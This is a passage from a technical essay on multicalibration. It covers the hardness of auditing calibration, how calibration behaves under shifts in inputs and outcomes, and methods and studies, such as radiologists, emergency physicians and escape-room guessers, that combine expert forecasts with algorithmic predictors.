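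The ordinary error is the largest K1 of any single function. K1 adds up absolute violations, and to remove the absolute values, one can multiply the violation at each prediction value by a sign, +1 or −1, chosen to make it positive. For a fixed pattern of signs, the sum is just the average of

h(x) · (sign for f(x)) · (y − f(x)),

and one call finds the h that maximises it. But the right pattern depends on h, so the auditor has to search over both together. There are 2^m patterns, which is about a million for 20 values and 10³⁰ for 100.

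The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can avoid this difficulty in general, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, because even approximating the ordinary error to within a small constant factor is NP-hard for some classes. These include classes in which the best function for given weights is very easy to find. The proof uses a known hard problem, dividing the points of a network into two sides so that as many links as possible run between them. Each point becomes a prediction value, and its sign indicates which side it is on. Finding the largest error would then give the best division.

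A rougher estimate is feasible, because fewer than 4m well-chosen sign patterns determine the ordinary error to within a factor of √m, apart from sampling error. With m = 100 values, an estimate of 0.005 would put the true error between 0.005 and 0.05.

These patterns also explain why learning can be easier. The learner chooses the predictions, so it can keep the violations small for all 4m patterns, by a margin large enough to offset the factor of √m. That margin requires more data, because reducing an error by a factor of √m takes m times as many cases. With m of about 1/ε, the number of cases needed rises from d/ε² to d/ε³. An auditor who receives somebody else's predictor can test the same patterns but cannot create the margin, and many predictors with low error lack it.

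### What an outside auditor can do

The hardness result concerns searches through huge classes. If a regulator names 1,000 groups and the predictor has 20 values, computing K1 for every group takes only 20,000 averages. Restricting the predictor to few values also helps with larger classes, because a million calls to a fast optimizer may be feasible.

For a large class and a predictor with many values, an auditor can require a low swap error. This standard is stricter, so a predictor that meets it also has a low ordinary error. Under the paper's bounds, estimating the swap error takes more data, about md/ε² cases compared with (d + m)/ε² for the ordinary error. With m = 20, d = 100 and ε = 0.05, and again ignoring constants and logarithms, these are 800,000 and 48,000 cases. The known lower bound for the swap error grows only as √(md)/ε², so fewer cases may be enough.

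A predictor with a high swap error may still have a low ordinary error. The auditor can then compute K1 on fresh data for each function that the search found. A large value for any of them proves a violation, but small values for all of them prove much less, because the worst function for the ordinary error may not be the worst at any single prediction value.

The developer must not have access to the auditor's data, since the developer could otherwise fit the predictor to them. If the predictor is randomized, the auditor also needs more than one score per person, because the estimates in the paper use the probability with which the predictor assigns each value to each input.

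Auditors may also lack complete outcomes. A hospital may know about some patients who had to return, while others went elsewhere and left no record. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* shows how to estimate violations from a representative sample of yes cases and a separate sample with unknown outcomes. Let π be the overall share of yes outcomes. Because only yes cases contribute to the average of h(x)·y,

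E[h(x)(y − f(x))] = π · E[h(x) | y = 1] − E[h(x)f(x)],

and the last term needs no outcomes. To test one level set, replace h(x) with zero outside it. In the four-type example, take h(x) = a in the level set where the b-only predictor returns 0.4. Half of all cases end in yes, and 30 percent of those have a = 1 and b = 0, so the first term is 0.15. The second is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. The difference of 0.05 is the violation of 0.1 times the level set's share of the population. The method needs an accurate value of π. Using 0.6 instead of 0.5 would raise the estimate from 0.05 to 0.08.

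### A measure that does not need bins

When a predictor rarely repeats a value, its estimated calibration error depends heavily on how one groups the predictions. If a perfectly calibrated predictor makes 10,000 predictions near 0.5, chance alone produces an average absolute calibration error of about 0.013 with ten equal bins and 0.12 with a thousand. Wide bins reduce this noise but let errors of opposite sign cancel.

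Guy and colleagues avoid choosing bins by using the running totals described earlier. For a group k with n_k members, D_k is the gap between the running total's highest and lowest values, including its starting value of zero, divided by n_k. The gap equals the largest absolute sum of residuals over any range of predictions. For the flawless predictor, D over the whole population is typically about 0.008.

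Small groups have noisier totals. The standard deviation that a well-calibrated group's final total would have is

σ_k = √(sum of f(x)(1 − f(x)) over the group) / n_k,

and the overall measure is the largest value of D_k · σ₀/σ_k over all the groups, where σ₀ refers to the whole population. In a sample of 10,000 from the four-type example, the b-only predictor is 0.2 too low on average for the 5,000 cases with a = 1. So D_k is about 0.2, the ratio σ₀/σ_k is 0.71, and the group contributes 0.14.

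A group of 100 people with the same average error would contribute only 0.02. The weighting can therefore make a serious error in a small group look minor. An auditor who cares about that group should report its D_k as well.

Like the cutoff form of calibration, the measure can also fail to detect errors that alternate between too high and too low. In the earlier example of 100 predictions with such errors, D is 0.001 although K1 is 0.1.

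Guy and colleagues also provide an algorithm that generates the groups, so users need not list them. It starts with the whole population, picks a feature at random, splits at the median of that feature's distinct values and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the group would become too small, recording every group along the way, and then starts again.

### When the mix of inputs changes

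Even with unlimited data, a check applies only to the population that supplied the data. The simplest change is covariate shift, in which some inputs become more common and others less so, while the average outcome f*(x) at each input stays the same. Let w(x) be the frequency of x in the new population divided by its frequency in the old one. Averaging over the new population is the same as taking a weighted average over the old one:

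E_new[h(x)(y − f(x))] = E_old[w(x)h(x)(y − f(x))].

The right side is the violation for the function w·h in the original population. So if w is among the tests that f passed, f's predictions are right on average in the new population. If the products w·h are also among those tests, f passes the test for each h in the new population too. The same reasoning works inside a level set, where one also divides by the average of w over that set.

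Suppose the share of cases with a = 1 rises from 50 to 80 percent in the four-type example. Then w is 1.6 when a = 1 and 0.4 when a = 0. The b-only predictor, which failed the test for a, is no longer calibrated. Now 52 percent of the cases with a prediction of 0.4 end in yes, as do 72 percent of those with a prediction of 0.6. If only the share of cases with b = 1 changes instead, w is constant within each level set and the predictor stays calibrated.

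Multicalibrated predictors can fail in the same way. In the a ≠ b example, the constant 0.5 is multicalibrated with respect to linear functions. If the share of cases with a = 1 rises to 80 percent and nothing else changes, w is a linear function of a, and half of all outcomes are still yes. But if a = 1 and b = 1 each hold in 80 percent of cases, independently, w contains the product of a and b and is no longer linear. The features then differ in 32 percent of cases, so the share of yes outcomes falls to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.392, and the constant is about 0.11 too high.

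The size of w matters when the violations in the old population are small but not zero. If every test with values between −1 and 1 has a violation of at most α, and w never exceeds W, we can test w/W and multiply the result by W, so the average error in the new population is at most Wα. For example, if the new population consists entirely of a group that made up 5 percent of the old one, W is 20, and a violation of 0.01 allows an average error of 0.2. If no test equals w but some test h comes close, the additional error is at most the root mean square of w − h times the root mean square of f* − f.

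Kim and colleagues developed this idea in a 2022 article in *PNAS* and called it universal adaptability. Propensity scoring, the usual way to estimate an average outcome for a new population, models how likely a case with given inputs is to come from the new population rather than the old one, and weights the old outcomes accordingly. This requires a new model for every new population. With a multicalibrated predictor, one can simply average its predictions over the new population's inputs. Ye and Li report that in empirical studies, including Kim and colleagues' work with health surveys, such predictors have matched and often outperformed propensity scoring, both overall and in subgroups.

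Ye and Li extend the theory under weaker assumptions. They bound the average error in the new population by the error of the propensity-score estimate plus terms for the remaining violations and for how well the tests approximate w. They also show that multicalibration carries over to the new population if the original tests include the products of the weights and the functions of interest. The first guarantee covers only the average error, so a predictor can satisfy it and still be wrong about individual members of the new population.

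No set of tests helps with inputs that never occurred in the old population, because the ratio w is then infinite. Lenders face this problem when they observe repayment only for the applicants they approved. A check on those records cannot establish anything about applicants of a kind that the lender always rejected, unless one assumes that the pattern among approved applicants also holds for them.

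### When the link between inputs and outcomes changes

A new treatment or a recession can change f* itself. Let c(x) be the change in the average outcome at x. If the mix of inputs stays the same, the new violation is

E_v[h(x)(y − v)] = old violation + E_v[h(x)c(x)].

Old data cannot bound the last term, so even f* can fail the test after such a change. For example, if a programme lowers everyone's risk by 0.1, the old f* overestimates the risk in every case by 0.1.

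Some changes in outcomes are easy to correct for. Suppose a programme cuts every risk by a fifth. Within each level set, all covariances with the outcome also shrink by a fifth, so the level sets still form a multicalibrated partition. Only their labels are wrong, and replacing each label with the new average outcome takes far less data than learning the partition again. The same repair works whenever the new average outcome is a linear function of the old one within each level set.

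Relabelling is not enough if the change depends on features that vary within a cell. In the a ≠ b example, the whole population is one cell. If a programme lowers the risk by 0.1 only when a = 1, the covariance between a and the outcome changes from 0 to −0.025, and the constant predictor is no longer multicalibrated, whatever its value.

Detecting such changes requires new outcomes. For a group with a risk of about 0.4, a change of 0.1 equals three standard errors with about 220 new cases. That is far fewer cases than a full check requires, but monitoring detects changes only in groups that somebody thought to monitor.

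### When predictions change the outcomes

Sometimes the predictor itself causes the change. Suppose a hospital arranges a follow-up visit for every patient with a prediction of at least 0.5, and the visit halves the risk of return. Patients whose risk would be 0.6 without a visit receive a prediction of 0.6, get the visit, and return in only 30 percent of cases. A check on the new data shows an average residual of −0.3 for these patients, although the prediction was right about the risk it was meant to measure.

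Refitting to the new outcomes makes things worse, because the predictor then returns 0.3 for these patients, the hospital stops arranging visits, and the risk goes back to 0.6. No single prediction for this group can be calibrated, because any value of at least 0.5 leads to a risk of 0.3 and any lower value leads to 0.6.

Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose a bank charges a higher interest rate when the predicted risk of default is at least 0.5, and the higher rate raises a group's risk from 0.4 to 0.6. Predictions of 0.4 and 0.6 are both correct once the bank acts on them. Either prediction would pass a calibration test on the resulting data, even though predicting 0.6 causes more defaults.

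In both cases, the average outcome for a given x is well defined only once we specify what the institution will do. The hospital could predict two risks for each patient, one with a visit and one without, and test each prediction against the outcomes of patients treated that way. But if every patient with a high prediction gets a visit, there are no data on how such patients do without one. To get those data, the hospital would have to withhold visits from some of these patients at random, exposing them to extra risk.

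## Using human judgement where the function class has nothing left to add

Within a cell of a multicalibrated partition, no function in H predicts the outcome much better than a constant, but a person might. Alur and colleagues use such partitions to test whether an expert's forecasts contain information that no function in H captures. In the cells where they do, the method uses the forecasts to improve predictions. It needs past cases with recorded inputs, expert forecasts and outcomes.

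### Extra information and rules outside the class

In the a ≠ b example, the probability of yes is 0.8 when the features differ and 0.2 when they are equal, and the whole population is one indistinguishable set for linear functions of a and b. Suppose an expert reports 1 when the features differ and 0 when they are equal. The expert knows only a and b but applies a nonlinear rule.

Now suppose that half of a hospital's patients return, and that its records don't help predict which ones. A doctor who examines the patients notices a symptom that isn't in the records. Half the patients have it, and 80 percent of those return, compared with 20 percent of the others. If the doctor reports 1 for patients with the symptom and 0 for the rest, these reports have the same relationship to the outcome as the other expert's.

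A developer could replace the expert who compares a and b by adding the indicator of a ≠ b to H. The doctor's reports add information that can't be computed from the records, so a predictor that uses them can have lower squared error than f*, which is the best predictor only among those that use the recorded inputs alone.

Cases with identical inputs can separate the two explanations. A physician who can tell which of several patients with identical X-rays has a disease must know something the X-ray doesn't show. But identical inputs are rare, especially when the inputs are images. Alur and colleagues also suggest letting H contain every function computable within some limit on resources. If the same limit applies to human reasoning, an expert whose forecasts no function in H can match must have extra information.

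### How much an expert's forecast adds

Take an α-indistinguishable cell S with average outcome ȳ, and write e for the expert's forecast, a number between 0 and 1. Alur and colleagues fit a straight line c·e + d to the outcomes in S. With all variances and covariances taken within S, the earlier formula for the best fit gives a squared error of

Var(y) − Cov(e, y)² / Var(e).

Var(e) is at most 1/4, so this error is at most Var(y) − 4Cov(e, y)². Var(y) is also the error of predicting ȳ for every case, which exceeds that of any h in H with values between 0 and 1 by at most 2α, as shown earlier. Together these give

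E[(y − c·e − d)² | x ∈ S] + 4Cov(e, y)² ≤ E[(y − h(x))² | x ∈ S] + 2α for every h in H.

Within the cell, a line fitted to one person's forecasts therefore has lower squared error than every function in H, by at least 4Cov(e, y)² − 2α. This holds however complicated H is, provided the cell is indistinguishable with respect to it.

In the a ≠ b example, α is 0 for linear functions. Half the cases have e = 1, and 80 percent of those end in yes, so the covariance between e and the outcome is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.15. The guaranteed gain is 4 × 0.15² = 0.09. The best line is 0.2 + 0.6e, which lowers the squared error from 0.25 to 0.16, the same error as f*.

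When α is not zero, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the covariance exceeds √(α/2) in absolute value, which is about 0.07 for α = 0.01. If half the outcomes are yes and the expert answers yes half the time, the expert has to be right about 64 percent of the time to reach that threshold.

The expert doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated, because the regression corrects the forecasts. An expert who always reports the opposite of a ≠ b has a covariance of −0.15 with the outcome and is just as useful. In a cell where the forecasts have no covariance with the outcome, the regression line is flat and the prediction is ȳ, so the method ignores the expert.

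Forecasts that look useless overall can still be informative within each cell. Suppose the average outcome is 0.3 in one half of the population and 0.7 in the other, while the expert's forecasts average 0.7 and 0.3. Reversing the averages contributes −0.04 to the overall covariance between forecasts and outcomes. If the covariance within each half is +0.04, the overall covariance is zero, even though the forecasts are informative in both halves.

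Alur and colleagues extend the result to nonlinear fits and to feedback such as a doctor's written notes. A model first turns the notes into a number between 0 and 1, which is used as e. If no further linear adjustment could reduce this number's squared error by more than η, the margin becomes 2α + η.

The finite-sample version assumes that the data for these fits were not used to choose the cells. Small cells remain a problem. In a sample of 10,000, a cell with 0.25 percent of the population has only about 25 cases for estimating how far to trust the expert.

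### Could a function in the class replace the expert?

Before automating a task, one might ask whether some h in H already accounts for everything the expert's forecast reveals about the outcome in a cell. In that case, the forecast and the outcome would be independent among cases with the same h(x). For classes of yes/no functions, Alur and colleagues prove that if such an h exists, then

|Cov(e, y)| ≤ √(α/2).

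A larger covariance therefore proves that no single function in H accounts for the expert's signal in that cell.

A direct calculation gives a stronger test. Let D be the expert's average forecast where h = 1 minus the average where h = 0. If the forecast and the outcome are independent within each of these two parts of the cell, all their covariance comes from the difference between the parts, so

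Cov(e, y) = D · Cov(h, y).

Since D lies between −1 and 1, the covariance is at most α in absolute value. For α = 0.01, this lowers the threshold from about 0.07 to 0.01.

The a ≠ b example shows why the theorem covers only yes/no functions. The linear function (a + b)/2 has zero covariance with the outcome, but it equals 0.5 exactly when the features differ. Its value therefore determines the expert's report, so it fully accounts for the expert's signal. The bound for α = 0 would be zero, but the covariance between the reports and the outcome is 0.15.

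An expert can pass the test without having extra information. If H contains only the indicators of a = 1 and b = 1, the covariance of 0.15 correctly shows that neither indicator accounts for the expert's reports, even though the expert uses only a and b.

### Radiologists and eight classifiers

Alur and colleagues applied the framework to eight classifiers that an earlier study had chosen from the leaderboard of a public competition in reading chest X-rays. The test data were 500 radiographs that eight radiologists had labelled. The majority vote of five served as the true answer, and the other three were the experts. The main task was to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. Over all 500 radiographs, the radiologists and the classifiers performed about equally well.

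With only eight functions in H, finding cells required no further training. Alur and colleagues described each radiograph by the eight classifiers' yes/no answers and used a standard clustering algorithm to sort the radiographs into two groups by similarity of answers. In one group of 148 patients, all eight classifiers answered yes for every patient. Every function in H is constant on this group, so the cell is exactly indistinguishable.

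The radiologists correctly cleared between 19 and 48 percent of the healthy patients in this cell, while the classifiers cleared none. The radiologists also missed between 7 and 27 percent of the ill patients. The published percentages imply that 42 of the 148 patients were healthy and 106 were ill, which lets us calculate the rest of the table.

| | Healthy patients cleared (of 42) | Ill patients missed (of 106) | Correct answers (of 148) | Squared error saved by regression |
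|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every classifier | 0 | 0 | 106 | 0 |
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | 107 | 0.016 |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | 97 | 0.008 |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | 107 | 0.007 |

Replacing the classifiers' answers with a radiologist's would hardly change the number of correct answers, or would reduce it. Regression makes better use of the same opinions. Of the patients radiologist 1 calls ill, 79 percent are ill, compared with 49 percent of those the radiologist calls healthy. Predicting 0.79 for the first group and 0.49 for the second lowers the squared error from 0.203 to 0.187 on the data used to calculate these shares.

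The radiologists in the study saw only the X-ray, so their advantage comes from reading it differently rather than from extra information. Alur and colleagues therefore regard the result as a lower bound on what a radiologist with access to the patient could add. However, the answer treated as correct is itself a vote of radiologists, so some of the agreement with it may reflect shared habits of reading X-rays. Because H contains only eight fixed functions, a newly trained classifier might also still separate the patients in this cell.

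The results were similar for fluid around the lungs and for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces. The results for an enlarged heart and for fluid in the lungs were in the same direction, but there was too little data to be conclusive.

### Escape rooms and regression trees

The second experiment used a much larger class. People looked at photographs of groups who had just attempted an escape room, a game in which players solve puzzles to get out, and guessed whether each group had succeeded. Some of the guessers had no training, while others first saw four, eight or twelve photographs with the answers. The algorithms used 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people, their ages and whether they were smiling.

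Alur and colleagues let H be the regression trees of depth at most five and ran LSBoost. The resulting predictor was right on 72.2 percent of new photographs, compared with 67.3 percent for the best of the four groups of people. Its predictions fell into three approximate level sets of 259, 309 and 292 photographs, and within each set all four groups' guesses were correlated with the outcome. Alur and colleagues conclude that people contribute information that no tree in H can extract from the features.

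That conclusion depends on the cells being indistinguishable, which Alur and colleagues say they could not necessarily verify, and the reported figures give reason to doubt it. The three level sets contain predictions of exactly 0, up to 0.1 and at least 0.9. If these were calibrated, at least 90 percent of the corresponding guesses would be right, not 72.2 percent. Cells can be indistinguishable even when the predictions attached to them are wrong, but predictions this overconfident suggest that the trees fitted chance patterns in the training data. A tree fitted to fresh data might then predict outcomes inside the cells, and people might be picking up the same pattern. Running one regression per cell on held-out photographs would test this.

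A smaller technical question is whether the theory covers trees of depth five. Alur and colleagues say that these trees are not closed under affine transformations, whereas Globus-Harris and colleagues count regression trees among the closed classes. The class is closed if leaf values can be any number, but not if they must lie between 0 and 1, as in Alur and colleagues' framework. The restriction makes no difference to the regressions, because the best tree predicts the average outcome in each leaf, which already lies between 0 and 1. So if no restricted tree improves on a constant, no unrestricted tree does either.

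### From better predictions to better decisions

In a sequel, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) studied 3,617 emergency patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. They treated a physician's decision to admit a patient as a forecast that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days or return after being sent home. Physicians admitted 86 percent of patients, and about 42 percent had one of these outcomes.

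Comparing identical cases rarely works because there are usually too few of them. A standard risk score for these patients uses only nine inputs, each with a few possible values, but the 2,893 patients in the training data still formed 669 groups with identical inputs, most containing a handful of people. LSBoost with trees of depth three reduced these to seven cells, within which the physicians' decisions remained correlated with the outcome. On 724 new patients, regressing on the decisions gave a squared error of 0.136, compared with 0.144 for the cell averages alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

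The cells also simplify the choice of when to consult a physician. In each of the seven cells, a hospital can admit everybody, discharge everybody or leave the decision to the physician, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. One policy consults physicians in a single cell and automates 86 percent of decisions. It lowers the admission rate for low-risk patients (those without a bad outcome) from 77.0 to 53.6 percent. But it admits only 97.4 percent of patients who have a bad outcome, compared with 99.7 percent for physicians, and clinical guidelines call for at least 99 percent.

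An expert can improve predictions without changing any decision. In the a ≠ b example, the expert moves the probability from 0.5 to either 0.2 or 0.8. Both are above the threshold of 0.1 in the umbrella example, so the expert's report would not change that decision. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the same report reduces the error rate from 50 to 20 percent.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) criticize the approach on this point in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*. They measure an expert's value by the average loss from keeping the original action after hearing the expert, and prove that this value is positive only if some possible opinion would make a different action better. They also pair a chest X-ray classifier with each of five radiologists on five conditions, and estimate how much the radiologist improves the predictions and the decisions in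 each of the 25 combinations.

The two kinds of improvement had an average correlation of 0.48 at a decision threshold of 1/2 and about −0.05 at 1/6, which suits a disease that is five times as bad to miss as to suspect wrongly. At 5/6, the radiologists had no estimated effect on decisions in 18 of the 25 combinations. Even among the tenth of cases where radiologist and classifier disagreed most, 97 percent of opinions did not change the decision.

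The same limit applies to the 148 patients whom all eight classifiers called ill. Radiologist 1's opinion moves the probability of illness from 72 percent to either 79 or 49 percent, and neither move crosses a threshold of 1/6 or 5/6. A covariance within a cell therefore shows that an expert could improve predictions, but deciding whether to pay for the expert's time also requires knowing how bad each mistake would be.

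Experts who act on their judgement are harder to evaluate than experts who only forecast. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) adapted a test by Alur and colleagues to college advisers at Georgia State University, who held 5,269 meetings with students in a trial of algorithm-assisted advising. The test looks for a statistical link between an intervention and later results among students an algorithm cannot distinguish. Five types of intervention, which made up about two thirds of all interventions, had such a link. The link could come from expert targeting, but it could also arise if advisers chose students at random and the intervention worked. Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational data alone cannot establish expert targeting, so they also read the advisers' notes, which often mentioned personal circumstances and money problems.

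### Combining opinions or delegating cases

Regression combines the expert's forecast with the information about the cell. Many systems instead delegate each case to either the person or the model. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) show that delegation is harder when the person has extra information, because that information isn't available to the rule that assigns cases.

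Suppose half of the patients with the same record have a certain visible sign. A model is right 70 percent of the time for patients with or without the sign, while a doctor is right 95 percent of the time for those with it and 40 percent for the rest. The doctor is right 67.5 percent of the time overall, so the best rule based only on the record is to use the model for all of these patients, which gives 70 percent accuracy. Sending only patients with the sign to the doctor would raise accuracy to 82.5 percent, but a doctor has to look at the patients to find out who has the sign.

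Combining avoids this problem because the expert gives an opinion before the system makes its prediction. However, a single yes or no doesn't show how sure the expert is. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, even the best combination of such an answer with the model's output loses some of what the expert knows. Asking for a probability, or asking several experts, would preserve more of that knowledge.

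### Users who follow the predictor only sometimes

In practice, users often decide when to rely on the predictor. Alur and colleagues describe one physician who ignores a risk score for patients with high blood pressure and another who ignores it for patients aged 65 or over. The score's errors matter only for the patients each physician uses it on, and these groups differ. A hospital can't build a separate score for each physician, so it needs one that works well for all of them.

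Let π(x) be 1 when a user follows the predictor and 0 otherwise, and let P be the share of a cell's cases in which the user follows it. Suppose that π and every product h·π, with h in H, have a covariance with the outcome of at most α in absolute value within the cell. Alur and colleagues prove that, among the cell's cases with π = 1, the squared error of predicting the cell average ȳ exceeds that of any h in H by at most

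6α/P.

The prediction ȳ does not depend on π, so the same predictor serves every user whose habits the condition covers.

The earlier formula for the gain gives a short proof with a better constant. Among the cases with π = 1, replacing ȳ by h(x) reduces the squared error by at most twice the average of (h(x) − ȳ)(y − ȳ). This equals

2(Cov(h·π, y) − ȳ · Cov(π, y)) / P,

where the covariances are over the whole cell. Both are at most α in absolute value and ȳ is at most 1, so the reduction is at most 4α/P. With α = 0.01 and a user who follows half the predictions, the margin is 0.08 instead of 0.12. For a user who follows a tenth of them it is 0.4, which is useless, but the total effect is limited because so few cases are involved. Averaged over the whole cell, the loss is never more than 4α.

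The test must include the products h·π, because passing it for h and π separately is not enough. In the a ≠ b example, take a user who follows the predictor only when a = 1. The constant 0.5 passes the test for every linear function and for this π. Yet among the cases with a = 1, the linear function 0.8 − 0.6b equals f* and lowers the squared error from 0.25 to 0.16. The constant fails the test for the product ab, whose covariance with the outcome is −0.075.

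Including the products requires a richer class than H. If H consists of trees of depth five and a tree of depth two describes when each user follows the predictor, the products are trees of depth seven, so multicalibration with respect to trees of depth seven is enough.

Some assumption about users is unavoidable. Suppose f differs from f* at an input x that occurs with positive probability, and a user follows f only at x. Then the constant f*(x) has a lower squared error than f over the cases where this user follows f. Alur and colleagues conclude that, when the possible inputs are countable, only f* is safe against every pattern of use.

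The theorem also assumes that users use only x to decide. A physician who overrides a score because the patient looks ill is using information that x omits. The patients whose scores the physician accepts are then healthier on average than others with the same records, so even f* would overestimate their risk.

Users may also respond to how confident a prediction appears. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) describes a guessing game in which participants saw an AI's confidence before making a final choice. Multicalibrating that confidence reduced its average misalignment with the participants' own confidence by a third, and the largest misalignment by almost half. It had minimal effect on the best results participants could have achieved.

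If people change their answers after seeing a prediction, a regression fitted to their unaided forecasts may no longer be right. In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) therefore describe a system that chooses whether to consult a person, what to show that person and how to combine the answers. The system learns to predict the result of each choice from past data, which must include examples of all the choices.

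Gao and colleagues' method requires only that predicted and actual average losses agree for the relevant policies, as does the omniprediction argument that compares real losses with simulated ones. One learned model can then serve many loss functions and many penalties for consulting a person. They tested the method with people simulated by a model fitted to real interactions. In a sarcasm-detection task, with each consultation penalized by the equivalent of 0.1 in accuracy, the better of their two versions consulted people in 4.7 percent of cases and scored 0.792 after penalties, compared with 0.776 for the best baseline. In a task about art, it did no better than the best baseline at any of the three penalties they tried.
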